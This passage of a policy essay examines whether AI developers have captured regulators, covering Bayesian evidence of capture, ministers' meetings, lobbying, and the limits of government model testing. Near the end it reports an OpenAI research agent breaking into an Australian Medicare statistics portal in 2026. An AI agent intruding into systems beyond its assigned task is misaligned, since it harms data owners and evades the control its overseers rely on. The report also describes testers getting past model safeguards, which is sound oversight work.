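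Wallach's sharpest example is a chapter by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee on rules that the US Department of Transportation wrote between 2002 and 2005. Yackee inferred capture where an industry participated disproportionately in the process, consistently influenced the result and seemed to work against other political actors. Wallach objected that an industry that won by having better arguments would produce the same data. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022), Yackee uses data on 41 rules and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to argue that people who lose a policy fight apply the label "capture" differently from people who win. She expected the losers to be more willing to call the process captured.

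Kwak admits that cultural capture is hard to prove, but replies that an effect can be real even if it is hard to test. Interest groups have every reason to attempt it, and it would go against common sense to assume that officials are immune. If a government guards only against bribery, that should therefore at least be a deliberate choice.

This reply justifies precautions better than accusations. A company can require two signatures on large payments without suspecting any particular clerk, and a government can likewise make sure its officials hear from more than one side. But the possibility of cultural capture is no reason to ignore what a particular official says. The mechanisms of capture could work for any group, which partly answers Wallach's complaint about one-sidedness. Some critics say environmental organisations have captured the Environmental Protection Agency, for example. To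 use the idea fairly, people have to ask the same questions about officials they agree with.

### What a decision can reveal

A worked example shows why a pro-industry decision is such weak evidence. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an industry has captured a given official. A captured official would make a certain pro-industry decision 80 per cent of the time, and any other official would make it 60 per cent of the time, for one of the ordinary reasons above. By Bayes' rule, the chance of capture after the decision is:

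P(capture | decision) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 0.36

Learning that an official made the decision raises the chance that the official is captured only from 30 to 36 per cent. Among 1,000 such officials, 240 of the 300 captured ones would make the decision, but so would 420 of the other 700.

Now suppose instead that the official has accepted a factual claim from a developer, for example that a safeguard stops nearly all misuse, and that independent tests then refute it. A captured official keeps repeating the claim 60 per cent of the time and any other official 15 per cent of the time. If this official keeps repeating it, the chance of capture rises from 30 to 63 per cent:

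P(capture | keeps claim) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.285 ≈ 0.63

Keeping the refuted claim is much better evidence of capture than making the pro-industry decision, even though captured officials are less likely to do it (60 against 80 per cent). Captured officials are four times as likely as honest ones to keep the claim, but only a third more likely to make the decision. If an official drops the claim, the chance that she is captured falls to about 17 per cent.

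Collecting more weak evidence of capture helps little if the same belief could explain all of it. Ten pro-industry decisions, each with a ratio of 4 to 3, would raise the chance of capture to 88 per cent only if the decisions were independent of one another once we know whether the official is captured. They aren't, because an official who has always believed in free markets will probably make all ten, so the tenth adds little to the first.

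*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* has the same problem. It found 249 cases fitting known patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The study defines capture as the process by which public bodies come to act for corporations instead of people, and it does not require intent, as Carpenter does. It usefully documents industry activity, but by Carpenter's standard its cases need further investigation before they can be called capture.

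Even an official who keeps a refuted claim may be a committed ideologue rather than captured. Suppose that 200 of the 700 uncaptured officials are ideologues and that 90 of them keep the claim, along with 15 of the other 500. The total is still 105, or 15 per cent. The officials who keep the claim now include 180 who are captured, 90 ideologues and 15 others. The test has almost eliminated the officials who follow evidence, but the ratio of captured officials to ideologues has risen only from 3:2 to 2:1. Separating those two groups takes other evidence, particularly about what the official believed before she dealt with the industry.

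| Explanation | Before contact with the industry | When independent evidence refutes an industry claim | When the government changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Held another view, or none | Tends to keep the claim | View lasts |
| Good evidence | Held another view, or none | Drops the claim | View lasts |
| Prior ideology | Already held the view | Tends to keep the claim | View lasts |
| Electoral politics | Followed voters | Moves if voters do | Position may change |
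| Orders from above | May have privately disagreed | Moves if superiors do | Position often changes |

The most useful records are dated ones, such as what an official wrote before taking the job and what she said after a claim turned out to be wrong. Comparing how she treats different sources also helps. An official who accepts a developer's unpublished test result but asks an academic critic for peer-reviewed data is applying a double standard, which the quality of the evidence cannot explain.

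Shared mistakes can help show where an official's beliefs came from, just as they can help reveal copying in an exam. Two students can reach the right answer separately, but an unusual wrong answer on both papers suggests that one copied the other. If an official repeats an odd assumption that appears only in one company's documents, she probably got it there. But she may have copied it because she was busy and had no other source, so the mistake doesn't show why she accepted it. The surveys of bank supervisors measured their attachment to the industry, and nobody seems to have collected evidence of copied mistakes among them.

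### When developers disagree

Before 2008, most banks wanted fewer constraints, so a pro-industry decision was fairly easy to recognize. Carpenter and Moss suggest that firms in an industry often agree on wanting lighter rules because these cut costs for all of them, whereas a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others.

AI companies and their investors, by contrast, hold at least three positions. Some want to build fast with few rules. Some think AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments should therefore regulate it or slow it down. Others want companies to set their own standards. This third position had a success on 29 September 2026, when industry executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives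 no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone.

A company can hold more than one of these positions, for instance by publishing its own safety standards while supporting a law that would make its rivals do the same. A legal duty to test models before release would be a defeat for developers who want few rules and a victory for those who want regulation. Anyone who says policy has moved "towards the industry" therefore has to specify which developers gained and what they gained.

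Older industries had similar splits. Capture theorists long cited the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which they thought protected established stations from competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found that broadcasters had disagreed about the expansion. Some were its strongest supporters, while engineers, radio manufacturers and amateurs opposed it for their own reasons.

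Tobacco is closer to the AI case, because a leading company, Philip Morris, lobbied in the 2000s for the FDA to regulate tobacco. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar presents the resulting law as part of a public health agency's victory over the industry, while Wallach thinks it is easy to see the law as protecting Philip Morris from upstart competitors. Both accounts could be partly right, since a law can save lives and also suit the market leader.

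### Sacks, Anthropic and the charge of capture

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that people should be both hopeful about advanced AI and afraid of it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

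Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a public statement a week later. He said the company wanted a single federal standard but had supported a California transparency law in the meantime. He also said that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

Sacks could easily have met part of Carpenter's standard, since Anthropic had lobbied in the open. He would also have needed to say what the public interest required, and show that the states had moved away from it and that Anthropic's efforts were a large part of the reason. Legislators had other reasons to act, and public opinion alone could have led them to favour regulation. The free-market think tank R Street, itself critical of "AI technopanics", cites a Pew poll in which 57 per cent of Americans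 rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25 per cent rated its benefits as high.

Amodei's reply answers the charge that Anthropic wanted to keep startups out well. It answers the wider suspicion of self-interest less fully, because a law that requires what a company already does will cost that company less than it costs large rivals that don't. But a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would support the same law, so Anthropic's support is about as uninformative as the pro-industry decision in the worked example. It would be more revealing if Anthropic backed a rule that cost it more than it cost its competitors, or opposed one that would hurt them without making anyone safer.

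Sacks's opponents could make the same accusation against him, saying that he had brought the industry's view to the White House from venture capital, where many investors wanted few rules. Görgen made a related complaint that the White House commitment of 2026 had turned the companies' self-regulation into state policy. The rival explanations apply here too, since Sacks may have believed in light regulation for years, and he served a president who favoured it.

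Scholars and policy analysts divide along similar lines. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Metcalf (2025) argues in the journal *AI & Society* that AI safety regulation is especially vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit it for economic or political advantage. R Street uses the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after the bootleggers who profited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales and the Baptists who believed in them. AI safety advocates are the Baptists, who sincerely want the rules, and the implied bootleggers are the companies that would profit from them. Dickinson (2026) goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that large technology companies are likely to shape any rules written specifically for new technology. He would rather rely on existing general law, such as the law on fraud and on compensation for harm.

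These arguments give good reasons to examine who helped write a safety rule and whom it would burden. They do not show that any particular rule is captured, and they are incomplete as a case against having rules, because some developers also want no rules. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasize certain goals. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and seven named cultural capture through status. Such interviews record what informed people suspect, which helps in deciding where to look for capture.

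By September 2026, people on both the left and the right distrusted AI rules designed by industry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, a column for the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) supported regulation but opposed leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Five days later, in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a column for the conservative Washington Examiner, Carney (2026) argued that "capture" was the wrong word because big business had created the regulations and so had no need to capture them.

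Carney's distinction is sound if capture means taking over a regulator that once served the public. Carpenter and Moss define capture more broadly, to cover laws as well as the agencies that apply them, and Stigler's original examples included state laws that industries had obtained for themselves. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a rule that AI companies wrote would count as capture if it served them at the public's expense and they had intended it to. The fact that they wrote it would be strong evidence that the industry acted, but a critic would still have to show that the public would have been better off with a different rule or with none.

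## How officials learn about frontier AI from its developers

Few ministers or legislators knew much about frontier AI when it became a political issue in 2023, and many of the people who did worked for developers. Dickinson writes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance usually turn for expertise to firms that have a stake in the answer. Governments could hire more experts, but a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila notes that private companies pay more. Officials therefore learn a good deal from developers through meetings, demonstrations, summits, training courses and, more recently, chatbots. Identity, status and personal ties could each affect what officials take away, to different degrees in different settings.

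### What policy experts have noticed

The fullest study of these channels is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Kevin Wei and three colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February of that year. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer at the time. Wei showed interviewees a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Six of these ways came up in at least seven interviews each.

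| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies host workshops on which harms from AI matter most |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately or at dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university labs that also need their computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Developers withhold details of their training data |
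| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Politicians echo the views of admired executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials think about and how they frame them. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know the most, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An official can lose such an argument without admiring or liking the company's representatives. Much of what the interviewees described was influence over information, which may have nothing to do with culture.

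Status is the only one of Kwak's three influences in the table. One interviewee said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as "old" and claim that only the engineers who build AI understand it. Another thought that politicians might copy an executive's views to get closer to "the cool tech CEO", which is almost exactly Kwak's second explanation of how status works. Interviewees also mentioned personal relationships, mainly as a tool of professional lobbyists, though one thought a company had gained influence through a particular executive's many friendships.

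Lobbyists made some appeals to identity, invoking party loyalty and, in Europe, national interest, but nobody suggested that officials had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak believes bank regulators did with finance. Most interviewees also thought that industry had not captured US policy on these models.

Interviews like these can reveal practices that leave little public trace. One interviewee, for example, described dinners at which hosts stretched the limits on gifts as far as they could. But interviews cannot show how often such practices occur or whether they change decisions. The figures 15 and 7 are the numbers of interviews in which a channel came up, and a widely noticed channel may still have little effect. Cultural capture is especially easy to miss, because an official who had absorbed the industry's outlook would probably not describe it as influence, and the sample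 included only one serving congressional staffer and no regulators. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose interviewees at random and warn against concluding that AI policy is already captured.

Newer work has not filled this gap. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which counted 249 cases in 100 news articles, says that it does not measure how much capture occurs. Two trained readers with a shared codebook labelled each article separately before discussing their differences. Their labels were identical for 21 articles, overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35. The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles that researchers had collected themselves, but in 3 per cent of the 75 that came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Other studies use official records. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines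 how public comments bring evidence to regulators, and *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the US Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024.

### Meetings, briefings and dinners

The UK government publishes a list of its ministers' meetings with outside organisations every quarter, so this channel is fairly easy to count. *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (Tech.eu, 2025) reports that Peter Kyle, technology secretary from July 2024 to September 2025, held 15 meetings with seven large technology and AI companies or their representatives in the first three months of 2025. Google and Anthropic had four each, Amazon and OpenAI two each, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia one each. The return for that quarter from Kyle's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) lists meetings with Anthropic, AMD, Microsoft, Google and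 Amazon over three days in early January, as part of a series about the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) describes released documents that give some idea of what Anthropic and Kyle discussed. The company had asked to see both Kyle and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and its policy chief met Kyle in January and March. The subjects included AI's energy needs, the action plan and the direction of future AI summits, and Kyle explained why the government was renaming the AI Safety Institute. Much of this was ordinary business between a minister and a large company, but a minister who explains his decisions to people he will see again next month is in much the same position as Kwak's bank supervisor, who softens a criticism to keep the relationship pleasant.

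Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson, called Kyle "too cosy with US tech giants" and said he should spend his time on British businesses. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* quotes his reply that meeting technology companies was "how you deliver value for the public". Both remarks offer little evidence about capture, because a technology secretary has to meet technology companies, and a count of those meetings means little without a count of his other meetings. Gary Gensler's estimate about the US derivatives regulator was more informative because it gave industry's share of the total.

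Ministers across the government held 90 meetings with executives from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft between July and December 2024, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. These companies have many interests besides AI, such as tax, competition and online safety, so the figure overstates how much officials heard about frontier models. The published returns can also understate contact. Hiru News carried a report that Varun Chandra, an adviser to Starmer, had held 16 undisclosed meetings with senior figures from US technology companies. A campaigner at Transparency International said that such meetings should count as lobbying.

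Organisations other than developers also got appointments. Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle, met Microsoft early in October 2025 for an introduction to the UK technology sector. In the next two weeks or so, according to the return from DSIT (2026), she also met the media regulator Ofcom, Universal Music Group, News UK and Stemettes, a group that encourages girls into science and technology. Universal Music Group came to discuss AI and copyright, on which rights holders and developers often want opposite things. Some of the meetings that a critic might count as "industry" therefore gave her arguments against what developers wanted.

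Officials below ministerial level met companies often, and in more sociable settings than ministers did. UKTN (2025) reported that DSIT officials met Google at least eight times in the last quarter of 2024, more often than any other company, and that one official flew out in October for a dinner and a "strategic dialogue". Google did not pay for the trip, which cost taxpayers more than £6,000. Earlier that year, officials had dined with Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and had lunch with IBM, according to UKTN (2024).

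Spotlight on Corruption's *Business groups providing hospitality get most government meetings, new analysis reveals* (2025) covers six economic departments from January 2019 to the July 2024 election, and the first three months of the new government. It found that the business groups that gave a department the most hospitality also got the most meetings there. The hospitality may have won them the meetings, but a group with a lot of business before a department has reasons to seek both, so the correlation would probably exist even if the hospitality had never influenced anyone.

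US disclosures show how much companies spend on lobbying more clearly than whom they meet. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, nearly 60 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a review of the filings by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). This money mostly buys ordinary advocacy, but it also pays for people whose job is to know officials personally. POGO notes that the companies disagree and that some favour more oversight, although a campaigner told it that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

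Nonprofit groups and unions lobby too, on a smaller scale. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. One interviewee said that elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. This obligation favours whoever employs the most lobbyists, whether or not the official likes them.

### Forums and summits

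Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, and three colleagues held nine private "AI Insight Forums" to help senators understand AI. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests. According to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven sessions came from labour unions. Unions, civil society groups and academics also attended the first session, but the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* notes that some senators objected to the closed doors and to being unable to ask questions.

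The balance of guests varied widely between sessions. At the eighth, on catastrophic risks, only seven of the 17 guests came from companies or investment firms, and two of those from frontier developers (Anthropic and OpenAI). The senators also heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading computer scientists who had called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and from the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers the risk of disaster unacceptably high. Schumer opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Russell said afterwards that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. He is not neutral, but his account suggests that a senator in the room could have noticed the pattern and discounted those answers.

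The ninth session, on national security, was much more one-sided. Most of the guests came from technology and defence companies, alongside two civil liberties groups and one union. In an opening statement of about 450 words, Schumer mentioned China or Chinese investors eight times, and he put the first questions to Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. People who spoke to Miller's publication said that Schmidt and most of the industry guests called for more government money to speed up military AI. The session is ambiguous evidence of agenda-setting by industry, because Schumer framed the issue around China before any guest had spoken. He may have taken that framing from earlier conversations with executives or from the many members of Congress who already saw China as a rival.

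The forums gave executives status by seating them as experts beside famous scientists, but they were a poor way to build relationships, since only two people spoke at more than one session. Old ties may still have influenced the guest list. One expert Wei interviewed recalled that Schumer's top aide had left for a policy job at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the first forum. Microsoft was also OpenAI's biggest backer, which could by itself explain the extra seat.

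International summits bring executives together with ministers and heads of government, so status matters even more there. During the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Elon Musk on a London stage. More than 100 unions, charities and other groups had complained in an open letter that the summit shut out the people AI affects most. The guest list did include academics and some civil society organisations, and independent scientists as well as developers were concerned about catastrophic risk, the summit's main subject.

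### Training courses and paid-for staff

Companies also teach officials directly. In July 2025 Kyle announced an agreement under which Google Cloud would help public bodies replace old computer systems and train up to 100,000 public-sector workers in AI and digital skills by 2030. That figure, reported by City AM, is a target and an upper limit. It does not show how many people have taken a course, or how many of them will work on AI policy. Most will probably learn to use tools, which they can do without adopting the company's views on matters such as competition law. The more plausible risk is that officials become so familiar with one supplier's products and vocabulary that they treat them as standard, even if they do not admire the company.

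Fellowships reach fewer people but put them closer to decisions. Industry money supports the posts of some congressional staff with technical backgrounds. The former staffer whom Wei interviewed said that extra technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to back the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be capture, since a fellow who hopes to return to the industry may share its dislike of strict rules, but it could equally be good advice, since people who understand the models will spot unworkable proposals. In either case, organisations without money to pay for staff have no such presence in congressional offices.

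Philanthropists have used the same method, and critics accuse them of the opposite bias. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from the foundation Open Philanthropy to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said the programme steered policymakers towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. R Street argues more generally that campaigners who meet lawmakers repeatedly can make some framings of a problem seem legitimate and push others aside, particularly in a new field where lawmakers know little. If this is right, safety advocates can gain as much influence from relationships and intellectual status as companies can.

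### A minister's questions to ChatGPT

In March 2025 New Scientist obtained records of Kyle's ChatGPT use under freedom of information law. The department had first refused the request, saying that some of the conversations were personal, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025). The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* reported that Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help him reach the widest audience, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. ChatGPT listed ten barriers to adoption in response to the question about businesses, according to Villegas's *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (2025).

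Kyle, the minister responsible for policy on AI developers, was taking advice from a developer's product, and nobody else was in the conversation to disagree. None of Kwak's three influences fits this well, because a chatbot has no social rank and ignoring its advice would not damage a relationship. The concern is closer to information capture in the everyday sense, since OpenAI decides how the chatbot is trained and Kyle could not easily check what had shaped its answer.

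The records are fairly harmless. Kyle's question about small businesses assumed that slow AI adoption was a problem to solve. A company selling AI would see it the same way, but Kyle already held that assumption when he asked ChatGPT. Nothing in the reported exchanges shows that an answer changed a policy. Copied mistakes are easier to find in chatbot logs than in dinner conversations, because the logs preserve the exact words.

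### From government to the developers

Several people who shaped British technology policy now work for AI companies. Former prime minister Rishi Sunak became a senior adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025 while still a member of Parliament, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak joins Microsoft and Anthropic* (2025). ACOBA, the official committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, had reviewed the paid Anthropic post a month earlier in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025). The Spectator Australia's *Why Big Tech keeps hiring Britain’s former politicians* (2026) reports that George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI, and that two former Downing Street advisers, Liam Booth-Smith and Cass Horowitz, also moved to American technology companies. Osborne is probably valuable to OpenAI for his knowledge of government and his contacts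 there. His job can hardly be a reward for decisions about frontier AI, because he left government in 2016, years before it was a political issue.

Matt Clifford's case is closer to AI policy. He wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the subject of Kyle's meetings in January 2025, and was the prime minister's AI adviser until later that year. The Stack reported that he joined Anthropic in September 2026 to lead its work with governments outside North America. At first he stayed on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research with public money, and Anthropic said he would take no part in the agency's dealings with the company. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, raised concerns about a conflict of interest, and Clifford resigned from the agency within days, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair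 over Anthropic role* (2026).

Clifford wrote the plan well over a year before he took the job, and nothing public suggests that he had the job in mind at the time. His move matters more for his future dealings with officials. Those who worked with him will now meet him as Anthropic's representative, and they may receive him more warmly than a stranger with the same arguments. Similar moves have happened in the United States. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, went to OpenAI, according to openDemocracy. San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) reported the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who also wrote about tobacco regulation in Carpenter and Moss's book on capture. People also move from developers to the government's testing institutes, bringing skills that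 the institutes would struggle to find elsewhere.

There is little direct evidence that briefings have made officials more trusting or more sceptical, because officials seldom record what they thought before and after. Close contact with the industry does not always lead to admiration, and some of its sharper critics have spent years inside it. Dex Hunter-Torricke, who worked in Silicon Valley and now advises British politicians on AI, told PoliticsHome that many technology leaders neither understand nor care deeply about the social effects of what they build. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who became a senior executive at Meta, told Computer Weekly that Silicon Valley was "always susceptible to ludicrous hyperbole".

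Clegg added that in conversations there he was often the only person "who'd ever been elected to anything". Officials and people in the AI industry had led very different lives, which may help explain why Wei's interviewees saw no sign that officials identified with the industry in early 2024. Each former minister or adviser who joins a developer narrows this difference a little, because officials then meet someone who used to do the same job.

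## Dependence on information that developers control

An official who had never met an AI executive would still depend on developers for most of what she knew about their newest models. Suppose she wants to know whether an unreleased model could help someone break into a hospital's computers. The developer holds the model, its training data, the results of the company's own tests, and the logs of the model's behavior during training and testing. Before release, the developer decides which outsiders may test the model, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. At release, it chooses which results to publish. If something odd later appears in the logs, its staff decide whether to investigate and, unless the law requires disclosure, whether to tell anyone.

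If all of an official's information comes from one developer, checking its claims against one another is a weak test of whether they are true. Her understanding can be skewed even if nobody lies. The developer's staff run the tests they think matter and look for problems where they expect them, so she will tend to miss whatever they missed.

This dependence makes cultural capture easier, since Kwak expects social influence to matter most where officials can't check a claim for themselves. It is not cultural capture in itself, because it doesn't require identity, status or friendship.

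### Too little information, or too much to check

A developer can leave officials badly informed by withholding facts they need, or by giving them more material than they have the time or skill to check. The second is called information capture. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, blamed it on US rulemaking law, which requires agencies to consider every comment but doesn't limit how long comments can be.

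An appeals court limits the pages, margins and font size of a brief, so lawyers have to do their own editing. But when people write to an agency, the agency does almost all the work of reading, and court rulings give the writers further reasons to put everything on the record. A company with enough lawyers and technical staff can therefore keep sending letters and memoranda, making calls, holding meetings and filing petitions throughout the rulemaking.

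Much of the damage comes from the effect on everyone else. Public interest groups with small budgets find each round more expensive to follow and harder to explain to their donors, and some leave midway. The agency then loses their help in spotting which of the company's claims are weak or trivial, and the threat of a lawsuit comes mostly from industry. Wagner expects this pressure to affect some of the officials' choices, though she doesn't think they give in on every point. Staff who are short of time may even be relieved to let industry draft the text, because the rule gets finished sooner.

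Information capture can happen without anyone trying to manipulate the process. It would then not meet Carpenter's requirement of intent, although the outcome for the public might be just as bad.

Wagner developed the theory from environmental rules, and it fits frontier AI only in part, because a minister may ignore a 200-page safety report without any court objecting. But the imbalance in effort carries over. A developer can claim in one sentence that a safeguard blocks nearly all misuse, while an outsider may need access to the model, specialist staff and weeks of work to check the claim.

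Wagner counts secrecy as another information cost, since people who can't get a document cheaply, or at all, are also at a disadvantage. Scarcity and overload are still worth distinguishing, because fixing one can worsen the other. Requiring developers to publish more would help officials who know too little, but could overwhelm those who already have more than they can read. Scarcity looks like the bigger problem in frontier AI so far, and Wei's interviewees had already noticed it with training data.

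### The terms of government testing

Government testing of AI models is meant to keep officials from having to rely on information from developers, the way the Federal Reserve relied on valuations from a dealer's own agent in 2008.

In the United States, CAISI's predecessor reached its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and carry out related research. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than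 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models that NIST did not name.

This access is much better than most academics get, but it gives CAISI little power. NIST presents changes to a product after testing as "voluntary product improvements", so if CAISI finds a danger, the developer decides what to do about it. The announcement contains no terms for publishing results or ending an agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI as updated memoranda of understanding that the government renegotiated to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. Either side could presumably withdraw. Bank examiners have a stronger position because the law entitles them to see a bank's books.

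The Commerce secretary also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI. CAISI therefore needs companies' goodwill while having to report unwelcome facts about their products, which gives its staff a reason to soften their findings. Political superiors also have power over CAISI. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out as its director after four days and replaced by Chris Fall. If that account is right, political superiors can change CAISI's leadership within days, whatever the developers want.

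The UK institute began work earlier and also depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle that governments should test models before release. The following April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to such access. By the end of 2024, the institute had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The British government has since signed memoranda with several developers. These are not legally binding, though a company that withdrew would break a promise and risk its reputation.

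UK AISI has described itself as a secondary check on developers' own testing, not a regulator, and it leaves release decisions to the companies. It publishes some of its results but withholds material that is commercially sensitive or could help an attacker. There are good reasons for both exceptions, but they mean that members of Parliament usually see only part of what the testers found.

### Do testers learn to doubt developers?

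Access could also counteract capture, because officials who examine models themselves may become less easily impressed by developers' claims. Several published findings support this.

In May 2024 UK AISI reported that fairly simple methods could get past the safeguards of all five large language models it had tested, which were already in public use. It did not name the models, so readers could not tell which companies' assurances had failed. That November it and its American counterpart published a joint report on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases they got past the safeguards they tested, but they cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. In 2025, according to OpenAI, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the product's safeguards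 against biological misuse.

CAISI has also published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but this is weaker evidence of its independence. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so CAISI didn't need the company's cooperation, and a poor result for a Chinese rival was welcome to American developers and the White House.

In the other cases, government testers found faults that the developers had missed or understated, and told them so. These cases are evidence against the idea that contact with developers simply makes officials credulous. They also create a record that helps distinguish capture from honest agreement.

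But testing makes people sceptical about narrow questions, such as whether a particular safeguard works, where an experiment gives a fairly clear answer. Someone can be very sceptical about a safeguard and still accept the developer's view of which dangers matter or how much risk is tolerable. The people who become sceptical are also mostly technical staff, while the decisions are made by ministers and legislators who may read only a two-page summary. None of these findings is known to have stopped a release.

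### Who knew first in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested a different part of the arrangement because they happened while OpenAI was training and evaluating its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Testing a model before release does not give officials access to the logs of what it has already done inside the company.

The best-documented case is from Australia. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, although OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented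 the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering billions of runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff there first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The news took 92 days to reach the top of the Australian government. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach. For at least 29 more, it had a written record of the breach while Australia knew nothing, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The 29-day delay justifies his complaint, but a developer can also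 hold evidence of a serious incident without knowing it. If an official had asked OpenAI in July whether its agents had broken into any government systems, the company could have given a wrong answer in good faith.

Görgen adds that, days after its email, OpenAI published a list of incidents alongside its new rules for reporting them, but left out the Medicare case. The omission may be innocent, since companies often keep quiet about a security flaw until the owner has fixed it. The tabled messages also show that Australian officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Even so, anyone who relied on the list would have been misled about the summer's incidents.

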